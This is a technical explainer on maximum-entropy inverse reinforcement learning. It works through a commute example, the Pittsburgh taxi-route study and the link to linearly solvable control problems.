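# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and control as inference

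## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of the situations it met and the actions it took. The agent may be a taxi driver, an animal or a robot. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, higher for those the agent favours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

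Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They assumed that an agent chooses whole courses of action with probabilities that rise exponentially with their reward, and looked for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The same exponential formula appears in control theory, where some researchers treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference ("control as inference").

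People infer rewards because writing them down is hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state the weights. An inferred reward can also apply in situations where copied actions don't help. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies at an intersection the driver never visited, while a habit of turning right at one particular intersection is no help there.

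For Google Maps, a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call this the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. Economists have long done something similar under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to untried policies. One group inferred the preferences of Danish car owners, who pay one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then simulated how those owners would behave if the tax were lower.

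### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A full description also specifies where the agent starts and when it stops, and often includes a discount factor γ, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards.

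Take a commute. At home a driver can enter the highway or set off along local streets, which lead straight to the office. Halfway along the highway there is an exit, where the driver can stay on or leave and finish on local streets. The states are home, exit and office, and there are three ways through:

| Route | Highway miles | Local miles | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 9 |
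| Local | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Each row is a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions from start to end. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A driver who enters the highway with probability 6/7, and stays on it at the exit with probability 2/3, follows the highway, mixed and local routes with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, R(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ). There is no discounting here because trips end. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the three routes have returns of −6, −9 and −12, and this driver's expected return is −54/7 (about −7.7). An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. Here that means taking the highway every day, which gives a return of −6.

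So far the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action always leads to the same next state. Now suppose that police close the exit one morning in ten, and a driver who tries to leave then has to stay on the highway. The transitions are now random, and a highway trip no longer proves that the driver preferred the highway. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves at intersections), and fitted trips from 25 taxi drivers.

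### Why the inverse problem has no unique answer

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, and tries to infer the reward r from recorded trajectories. Too many rewards make the recorded behaviour optimal for optimality alone to identify r. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then earns the same return and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, treated it as a key issue in every case they studied, and suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy clearly outperforms other policies.

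Many nonzero rewards also explain the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes the highway every day, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the rewards for a highway mile and a local mile. The highway route is at least as good as the other two whenever 3θ₁ ≥ 2θ₂, which holds for half of all possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂). The commuter might love highways, be indifferent to highways and hate local streets, or dislike all driving but mind a local mile at least one and a half times as much as a highway mile. A longer record of the same commute would not distinguish between these preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

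Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other differences between possible rewards change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited, which are the states the reward was needed for. Demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

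Real demonstrators also vary their behaviour, which causes a problem if every demonstrated choice must be optimal. Suppose the commuter takes the highway four days in seven, the mixed route on two and the local streets on one. All three routes can be optimal only if they have equal total reward, which requires 3θ₁ = 2θ₂. The inferred reward therefore cannot reflect the commuter's apparent preference for the highway.

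### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate a demonstrator well without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is linear in known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of measurable properties of a step (miles of each road type, say) and θ is a list of weights. Adding up along a trajectory gives R(τ) = θ · f(τ), where f(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals. For any policy π, then,

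E[R(τ)] = E[θ · f(τ)] = θ · E[f(τ)].

Two policies with the same expected feature totals therefore have the same expected return, whatever θ is. An imitator who matches the demonstrator's expected feature totals does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, without learning θ. If the two vectors of expected totals are within a distance ε of each other and θ has length at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

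Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the widest margin drops to ε. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The final imitator may be a mixture, which chooses one policy from the list at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of a trip and follows it throughout. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

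They stated explicitly that the weights found along the way need not be the expert's. This limits the guarantee's usefulness, because it covers performance only in the environment where the matching took place. If the city builds a new road, a policy that used to match the driver's features may no longer do so, and the weights are a poor guide to what the driver would do next because they were never meant to recover the driver's own.

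Matching feature totals is also ambiguous. Suppose the observer keeps only the totals from seven commutes, which are 30 highway miles and 8 local miles. Three different weeks of commutes would give those totals.

| Week | Highway | Mixed | Local | Entropy of the route shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 days | 4 days | 0 days | 0.68 |
| B | 4 days | 2 days | 1 day | 0.96 |
| C | 5 days | 0 days | 2 days | 0.60 |

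All three take 54 minutes of driving, and they would also tie under any other weights on the two kinds of mile. Week C is a coin-flip mixture that Abbeel and Ng's method could return. It never uses the mixed route, though the totals give no reason to avoid it. Ziebart and colleagues criticised feature matching because many mixtures of policies fit the same totals and earlier work offered no principled way to choose among them. They use the quantity in the last column to choose.

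### Entropy and the maximum-entropy principle

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x),

with natural logarithms throughout. A driver who picks between two routes by tossing a fair coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693. One who takes the first route nine times in ten has −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325, and one who never varies has zero.

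The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ g) = Σₓ p(x) log (p(x) / g(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. From the nine-in-ten driver to the coin-tosser it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.368. In the other direction it is about 0.511, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. The divergence of p from a uniform distribution over n outcomes is always log n − H(p), which here is log 2 − 0.325 ≈ 0.368. Raising the entropy of p is therefore the same as reducing its divergence from uniform.

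In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with partial information should choose the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with what they know. In the commute example this is week B, which has higher entropy than any other distribution with the same average mileage, including those that do not come out in whole days. Ziebart and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that the chosen distribution should favour one path over another only as far as the feature averages require.

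That is appealing, but it does not explain why entropy should be the measure. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, give a firmer argument, which they trace back at least to 1979. A forecaster announces a distribution g, an outcome x occurs, and the forecaster incurs the log loss −log g(x), which is small if g gave x a high probability and infinite if g gave it zero probability. An opponent chooses the true distribution from those with the known averages. To minimize the worst-case expected loss, the forecaster should announce the maximum-entropy distribution.

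The proof uses a distribution p* that has the required averages and the form p*(x) = exp(θ · f(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add to 1. Such a distribution exists under mild conditions. Its log loss on outcome x is log Z − θ · f(x). This is linear in the features, so its expected value is the same for every distribution the opponent may choose. That value must be H(p*), since p* is one of the choices. Against any other forecast g, the opponent can play p*, which gives g an expected loss of H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ g). This is larger than H(p*), so g has a worse worst case than p*. p* also has the highest entropy of the permitted distributions. The entropy of a distribution is the smallest expected loss that any forecast can achieve against it, and forecasting p* achieves H(p*) against every permitted distribution, so none can have entropy above H(p*).

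In the commute example, the week B forecast has a log loss of 0.56 on a highway day, 1.25 on a mixed day and 1.95 on a local day. Its average loss is 0.96 over each of weeks A, B and C. A forecast of one third for each route has a loss of 1.10 every day, and the week A forecast has an infinite loss if the driver ever takes the local streets.

How far this justifies the principle is open to dispute. Grünwald and Dawid decline to take sides, but they note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The argument also assumes log loss and correct averages, and in practice the averages are estimated from a finite sample. This sampling error is a minor problem for IRL if the features have bounded size because, according to Ziebart and colleagues, the likely error in the averages then grows only with the logarithm of the number of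 features.

### Notation and signs

Apart from the constraints on the averages, maximising entropy treats all outcomes alike. Often one would rather start from a distribution that favours some outcomes, and then one matches the averages while minimising the KL divergence from that distribution. For trajectories, the starting point is the reference distribution q(τ), and the solution is p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ_τ q(τ) exp(R(τ)) is the partition function. As before, r is the reward of one step, R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory, and θ denotes the weights when the reward is linear. Ziebart and colleagues write ζ for a trajectory, and Abbeel and Ng write w for the weights.

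This formula reproduces Week B when q is uniform and the reward is zero per highway mile and −(log 2)/2 ≈ −0.35 per local mile. The exponentiated rewards of the three routes are then 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Many papers omit a uniform q because it cancels, which changes Z (here from 7/12 to 7/4) but not the probabilities.

Control theorists and route planners usually use cost, which is minus the reward. Ziebart and colleagues also use cost for their taxi drivers, combining time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance. With this convention, exp(R(τ)) becomes exp(−cost), and the local mile above has a cost of 0.35.

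## The probability of a trajectory

The commute example needed only a uniform reference distribution, because its roads are predictable. In general the transition probabilities supply it. For a trajectory τ that starts in state s₁ and continues through actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the reference weight is

q(τ) = p₀(s₁) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where p₀(s₁) is the probability of starting in s₁. The model is again

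p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

If two trajectories have the same reference weight, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their rewards. A trajectory with one unit more reward is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

This q includes the probabilities of the environment's responses but not those of the agent's actions, so its weights usually add up to more than 1. This doesn't matter, because any constant factor in q cancels against Z. If every trajectory has the same length and every state offers the same number of actions, q is proportional to the distribution of an agent who picks each action uniformly at random. Otherwise the two can differ. In the commute example, q gives each of the three routes a weight of 1, but a driver who tossed a coin at each junction would take the local streets half the time.

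Z also has to be finite. It always is when trips have a maximum length, but Ziebart and colleagues point out that without one it can be infinite even if every step has a negative reward. Suppose that, for every n, 2ⁿ routes reach the destination in n steps, and that each step has a reward of −c. Together those routes contribute (2e^−c)ⁿ to Z. The sum over all n is finite only if c is greater than log 2 ≈ 0.69, because otherwise the number of routes grows with n at least as fast as the weight of each route shrinks.

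### Deriving the formula

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the model from a constrained minimisation. Let f̃ be the average feature totals of the demonstrations. Among all distributions over trajectories with expected feature totals f̃, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from q. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here a vector θ for the features and a number μ for the requirement that probabilities add to 1:

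L = Σ_τ p(τ) log (p(τ) / q(τ)) − θ · (Σ_τ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) − μ (Σ_τ p(τ) − 1).

At the solution, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

log (p(τ) / q(τ)) + 1 − θ · f(τ) − μ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) exp(μ − 1). The last factor is the same for every trajectory, and since the probabilities add to 1, it must equal 1/Z. (The published proof has μ + 1 here, a sign error that doesn't affect the result because Z absorbs the constant.) The multipliers θ are the reward weights. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, not from an initial assumption that agents choose in proportion to exponentiated reward.

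To see that this is a minimum, take any other distribution p′ with the same expected features. Since log (p(τ) / q(τ)) = θ · f(τ) − log Z is linear in the features, it has the same expected value under p′ as under p. It follows that

KL(p′ ‖ q) = KL(p′ ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q),

and the first term on the right is positive unless p′ = p. So the solution is unique as a distribution, though more than one θ may produce it.

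If the environment is deterministic and the starting state is known, q(τ) is 1 for every possible trajectory and 0 for every impossible one. The KL divergence from q is then just −H(p), so the closest distribution to q is the one with the highest entropy, and the formula becomes

p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z.

This is the 2008 formula, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents MaxEnt IRL this way. Other papers keep the transition probabilities in the formula. One is *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025). Another is *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this version to learn controllers for chemical reactors.

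### The 2008 argument for random transitions

Ziebart and colleagues reached the general formula by a different and less rigorous route. They imagined settling all the environment's randomness in advance. An outcome sample o specifies the next state for every action, so that once o is known the environment is deterministic and the simpler formula applies. Averaging over outcome samples gives

P(τ) = Σₒ P(o) I(τ, o) exp(R(τ)) / Z(o),

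where I(τ, o) is 1 if τ is possible under o and 0 if not. Each outcome sample has its own partition function Z(o), because different trajectories are possible under each. Computing this sum is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every o. A common Z can move outside the sum, which leaves the total probability of the outcome samples that allow τ. That total is the product of the transition probabilities along τ, so the result is q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

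The commute in which police close the exit one morning in ten shows what the assumption costs. With the exponentiated rewards from before (1 for the highway, 1/2 for the mixed route and 1/4 for local streets), Z(o) is 7/4 when the exit is open. When it is closed, the mixed route is impossible but a failed attempt to leave becomes possible, with the same reward as the highway route, and Z(o) is 9/4. The two formulas give these probabilities:

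| Trajectory | Separate Z for each outcome | One Z for all |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the highway | 0.559 | 0.556 |
| Leave at the exit | 0.257 | 0.250 |
| Try to leave, find the exit closed | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Local streets | 0.140 | 0.139 |

Here the approximation is close, since closures are rare. It would be worse if a common event changed which good routes were available.

Snoswell and colleagues show that the formula is the exact solution of the KL problem above, so it doesn't need the constant-Z assumption. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had themselves called the 2008 treatment approximate and proposed measuring entropy relative to an "uncontrolled distribution" built from the transition probabilities.

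However, the formula can be derived exactly and still be a poor model of an agent, because the KL problem allows any distribution over trajectories, including ones that no policy could produce. In both columns of the table, the driver finds the exit closed in more than one in ten attempts to leave the highway, as if the driver's choices could influence the police. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) notes more generally that the maximum-entropy solution may not be consistent with the true transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer recommend using maximum causal entropy instead whenever transitions are random.

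### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the value of θ, which has to make the expected features equal f̃. Maximum likelihood finds it. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

ℓ(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ) + c,

where c is the average of log q(τ) over the demonstrations and does not depend on θ. The demonstrations therefore affect the fit only through their average features. The gradient of log Z is

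∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z) Σ_τ q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) f(τ) = E_θ[f(τ)],

the expected feature totals under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is thus

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f(τ)],

or demonstrated features minus expected features. It is zero exactly when the two match, so maximising the likelihood also solves the constrained problem. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee then covers the fitted model.

In the seven recorded commutes, the driver averaged 4.29 highway miles and 1.14 local miles per trip. With both weights starting at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so the expected mileage per trip is 3 highway miles and 2 local miles. The gradient is (1.29, −0.86), so the first step raises the reward for a highway mile and lowers it for a local mile. Later steps make smaller changes in the same directions until the route probabilities reach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as in week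 B.

Each step requires the expected features under the current weights. A city has too many possible trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed these expectations with dynamic programming.

Some papers state the fitting problem as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the model's. Lin and colleagues show that this is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood, because the demonstrator's entropy doesn't depend on θ. The derivation instead used the divergence from the model to q, before θ had appeared. In MaxEnt IRL the distribution is over trajectories and the fit returns a single vector of weights, so Gammelli and colleagues' description of it as a search for a distribution over reward functions is misleading.

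### When the likelihood is concave

The matrix of second derivatives of log Z is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so log Z is convex. The log-likelihood ℓ is concave because it subtracts log Z from θ · f̃, which is linear in θ. Every local maximum of a concave function is global, so an algorithm that keeps increasing ℓ cannot get stuck at a lower maximum. (Papers in this field often call the log-likelihood "convex", meaning that maximising it is a convex optimisation problem.)

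The argument holds for both random and deterministic transitions. It requires the reward to be linear in θ, and both q and f̃ to stay fixed as θ changes. A neural-network reward is generally not linear in θ.

In a footnote to their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood for random environments "incomplete (and non-convex)". Snoswell and colleagues call theirs convex and make no exception for random transitions. These descriptions apply to different functions. The footnote is about reducing the effect of luck on the demonstrated averages. If the commuter happened to meet a closed exit on three mornings out of seven, the recorded mileage would be a poor guide to the policy's average mileage. Ziebart and colleagues suggest fitting the model to the recorded averages, running the resulting policy in the MDP to get better averages, and repeating. The averages then change with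 the weights, so the proof of concavity no longer applies. Snoswell and colleagues keep f̃ fixed at its recorded value. In their later paper, Ziebart and colleagues add the missing condition, describing the function as convex "given the agent's expected feature counts".

Concavity does not guarantee a unique answer, or even a finite one. In the commute example, every route satisfies 2 × (highway miles) + 3 × (local miles) = 12. Adding 2k to the highway weight and 3k to the local weight therefore adds 12k to every route's reward and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The weights (0, −0.35) fit the seven commutes exactly as well as (−0.23, −0.69), which correspond to a constant penalty per minute. Gradient ascent from zero ends at about (0.16, −0.11), which would mean that the driver enjoys highway miles. Snoswell and colleagues say that the KL formulation yields unique reward parameters,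 but that is true only if no combination of features is constant across trajectories.

If the commuter takes the highway every day, no finite weights maximise the likelihood. Making the highway more attractive always raises the likelihood, so the weights grow without limit. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing for bounded errors in the feature averages is equivalent to penalising the absolute sizes of the weights. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), their companion paper on the taxi data, penalised squared weights, which also makes the solution unique.

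### Three routes with equal reward

Before 2008, probabilistic versions of IRL usually modelled one action at a time. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. This action model looks similar to the trajectory model, but Ziebart and colleagues give a simple example where the two make different predictions.

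Three routes from A to B have the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver at A chooses between two roads. The best continuation is equally good on both, so each road gets 50%. Routes 1 and 2 split the shared road's 50% evenly, so each gets 25%. The action model's probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

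| Route | Trajectory model | Action model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% |

The trajectory model can also assign probabilities one action at a time, but it makes each action's probability proportional to the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the routes that begin with that action. Under this model, the driver at A therefore takes the shared road two thirds of the time.

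Ziebart and colleagues regard the action model's behaviour as a defect, known as label bias in work on sequence labelling. Routes through places with many branches lose probability whatever their reward, so the best route may not be the most probable. If route 3's reward were 0.1 lower than that of each other route, the action model would give it a probability of 47.5%, and each of the better routes about 26%. The trajectory model would give it 31%, and each of the others 34%.

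But giving each route a probability of one third is not always sensible either. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the case where routes 1 and 2 differ only over negligible stretches. The two are then almost the same route, so one would expect probabilities near 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as in the action model. The exponential formula can't produce these while the rewards are equal, because the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on their own rewards. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives and have long criticised it. Maximum causal entropy IRL has the same problem here, since it is identical to MaxEnt IRL when transitions are deterministic. Mai and colleagues proposed a more general entropy that can partly account for overlap between routes, and it predicted both taxi trips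 and simulated grid-world paths better than the standard version.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested this on people by asking online participants to choose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar, equally short paths on the right. The exponential formula, calibrated on the first group, predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. The paper's alternative formula divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths there are, and predicts no change from 47.5%. The result was clearly inconsistent with the exponential prediction and compatible with the alternative, but with only 37 people in the second group, the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect of the extra paths.

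Bobu and colleagues present their model as a replacement for the exponential one, but it also fits the general formula. It keeps the same exponential term and uses a different q, which gives less weight to trajectories with many near-duplicates. The experiment is evidence against treating every path on a map as a separate option with equal weight.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with alternatives on real taxi routes. Their 25 Yellow Cab drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, and carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles. The loggers recorded each cab's position every 6 to 10 seconds while it was moving. Software matched these readings to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stood still for long enough. This rule was imperfect because dropping off a passenger can take less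 time than waiting at a traffic light. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

Each trip had 22 features, all of them totals, such as the miles on each type of road, the miles in each speed category and the number of hard left turns. The model used one vector of weights for all drivers, and the destination of each trip was known. For each test trip, the researchers compared the model's most likely route with the one the driver took.

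| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model's weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin, and does not assign probabilities to routes. MaxEnt IRL outperformed every other method on every measure, with differences statistically significant at the 1% level. But when predicting the single most likely route, it was only about one percentage point better than choosing the best route under the action model's weights. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all, which MaxEnt IRL and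 the action model both do.

The gap in log probability is larger but harder to interpret. MaxEnt IRL's average of −6.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 940 for the route a driver took, against 1 in 2,700 under the action model. Ziebart and colleagues trained MaxEnt IRL within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and excluded most loops. In the general formula, this means setting q to zero for all other paths. If they used the same restriction to compute the log probabilities, MaxEnt IRL had fewer paths to spread its probability over, which would account for some of its advantage. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the log probabilities are for training trips or test trips.

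In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues raised the matched distance to 82.6%, with 61.0% of trips at least 90% matched. They added time of day, accidents, congestion, closures and a separate cost for each road segment. They also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra features. A test on turns shows the effect of the time and traffic information more clearly. Given the destination, the model predicted 91.0% of drivers' choices at intersections without that information and 93.2% with it. The best model that only counted drivers' past choices at the same intersection predicted 86.2%.

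## Passive dynamics as the reference point

So far q has contained the environment's transition probabilities and treated all the agent's actions alike. Many systems also have a default behaviour, which control theorists call the passive dynamics. A boat with its engine off drifts with the current, and a raised leg swings down under gravity. The passive dynamics give the probability p(s′ | s) of each next state when the agent exerts no control, so this probability is not conditioned on an action. If q comes from the passive dynamics, an observer can infer a lot about what a boat's pilot wants when the boat heads upstream, but little when it drifts downstream.

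Emanuel Todorov built a class of control problems on this idea, the linearly solvable MDPs (LMDPs). The agent has no list of actions. Instead it picks the probabilities u(s′ | s) of the next states directly, and at each step it pays

c(s) + KL(u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s)),

where c(s) is the cost of being in state s, or minus its reward. The second term is the control cost. Making an event certain costs minus the logarithm of its passive probability, so it costs 0.69 to fix a coin toss and 4.6 to guarantee a one-in-a-hundred event. Events that the passive dynamics rule out are unavailable at any price. Without the control cost the problem would be trivial, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out, because the agent would always jump to the cheapest state.

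### Solving the control problem

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s to the end of the trip. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = c(s) + min over u of { KL(u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s)) + Σ u(s′ | s) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. In an ordinary MDP, the minimum over actions makes this equation nonlinear and hard to solve. Here it has a simple solution, which Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, derives step by step. Define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). The expression in braces is then

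Σ u(s′ | s) log [u(s′ | s) / (p(s′ | s) z(s′))] = KL(u ‖ u*) − log Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′),

where

u*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ p(s″ | s) z(s″).

Only KL(u ‖ u*) depends on the agent's choice, and it is zero when u = u*. The optimal agent therefore multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. Putting u* back into the Bellman equation and exponentiating gives

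z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′),

with z(s) = exp(−c(s)) in the states where trips end. This equation is linear in z, hence the name.

It also shows how probable each whole trajectory is. By the linear equation, the denominator of u* equals z(s) exp(c(s)), so

u*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) exp(−c(s)) z(s′) / z(s).

Multiply these probabilities along a trajectory from s₁ to its last state. Every z in the middle appears once above the line and once below, and cancels. What remains is

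p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / z(s₁),

where q(τ) is the product of the passive probabilities along τ and R(τ) is minus the sum of the state costs. This is the reward-weighted trajectory distribution, with Z = z(s₁). Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, likewise note that z(s₁) "acts as a partition function". The previous section derived the formula as the distribution closest to q that matches some averages. Here the same formula describes what an optimal agent does, and −log Z is the lowest total cost that the agent can achieve.

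In the commute example, each stretch of road is a state, the passive driver tosses a fair coin at each junction, and the exponentiated rewards for the three routes are still 1, 1/2 and 1/4. We calculate z backwards from the destination. It is 1 for staying on the highway past the exit and 1/2 for leaving, so it averages 3/4 at the exit. It is 1/4 for the local streets, so z at home is the average of 3/4 and 1/4, which is 1/2. Under the optimal policy, the driver enters the highway with probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4 and stays on it with probability 2/3.

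| Route | Passive driver | LMDP driver | MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Mixed | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| Local | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/7 |

### When uniform passive dynamics give MaxEnt IRL

Ziebart and colleagues presented MaxEnt IRL as a way to estimate a distribution. It was unclear whether the method corresponded to any control problem until Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) compared its trajectory formula with the one for linearly-solvable MDPs (LMDPs) in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They concluded that MaxEnt IRL is an inverse method for LMDPs whose passive dynamics are uniform over the possible next states.

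However, the last two columns of the table differ even though the coin-tossing driver's passive dynamics are uniform at every junction. The equivalence also requires the condition from the previous section, that all states offer equally many options and all trajectories are equally long, because uniform passive dynamics give a trajectory the reference weight Π 1/n(sₜ), where n(s) is the number of successors of state s.

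Otherwise, we must add log n(s) to the reward of each state to compensate for the difference. In the commute, this adds log 2 at home and at the exit. The desirability of home rises from 1/2 to 7/4, which is the MaxEnt partition function found earlier, and the driver enters the highway with probability 6/7.

In the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, the uniform passive dynamics give those two routes probability 1/4 each and the third 1/2. Since no route is better than another, the LMDP driver gains nothing by deviating from the passive dynamics and keeps these probabilities. They match the action model's predictions, whereas MaxEnt IRL gives each route probability 1/3. Adding log 2 to the reward where the shared road splits makes the LMDP probabilities 1/3 as well.

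The logarithm comes from the identity H(u) = log n − KL(u ‖ uniform). Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter gives a second interpretation of LMDPs, in which an agent in a deterministic environment randomises its actions and receives a bonus equal to their entropy. This agent matches MaxEnt IRL exactly. In a state with n(s) options, it receives log n(s) more than an agent penalised by the KL divergence from uniform. For both models to explain the same behaviour, the MaxEnt reward must therefore be lower in states with more options.

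The difference also affects whether Z is finite. In the earlier example with 2ⁿ routes of length n, MaxEnt IRL needed a cost of more than log 2 per step. With uniform passive dynamics and two successors per state, q halves at each step, so any positive cost per step is enough.

Dvijotham and Todorov consider the restriction to uniform passive dynamics serious for physical systems, which often have passive dynamics that a controller can exploit. Their criticism applies to the 2008 formula for deterministic environments, but q in the general formula already includes the transition probabilities. If rewards depend only on states, summing over the actions shows that the general formula also describes an LMDP. The passive dynamics of this LMDP are those of an agent who picks actions uniformly at random, and its reward includes the logarithm of the number of actions.

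### Inferring costs from single steps

The inverse problem is now to recover c from a record of transitions, given the passive dynamics. Dvijotham and Todorov's main algorithm, OptV, first infers v. Let a(s′) be the number of recorded arrivals in s′, and b(s) the number of departures from s. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the record is

L(v) = Σ a(s′) v(s′) + Σ b(s) log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)).

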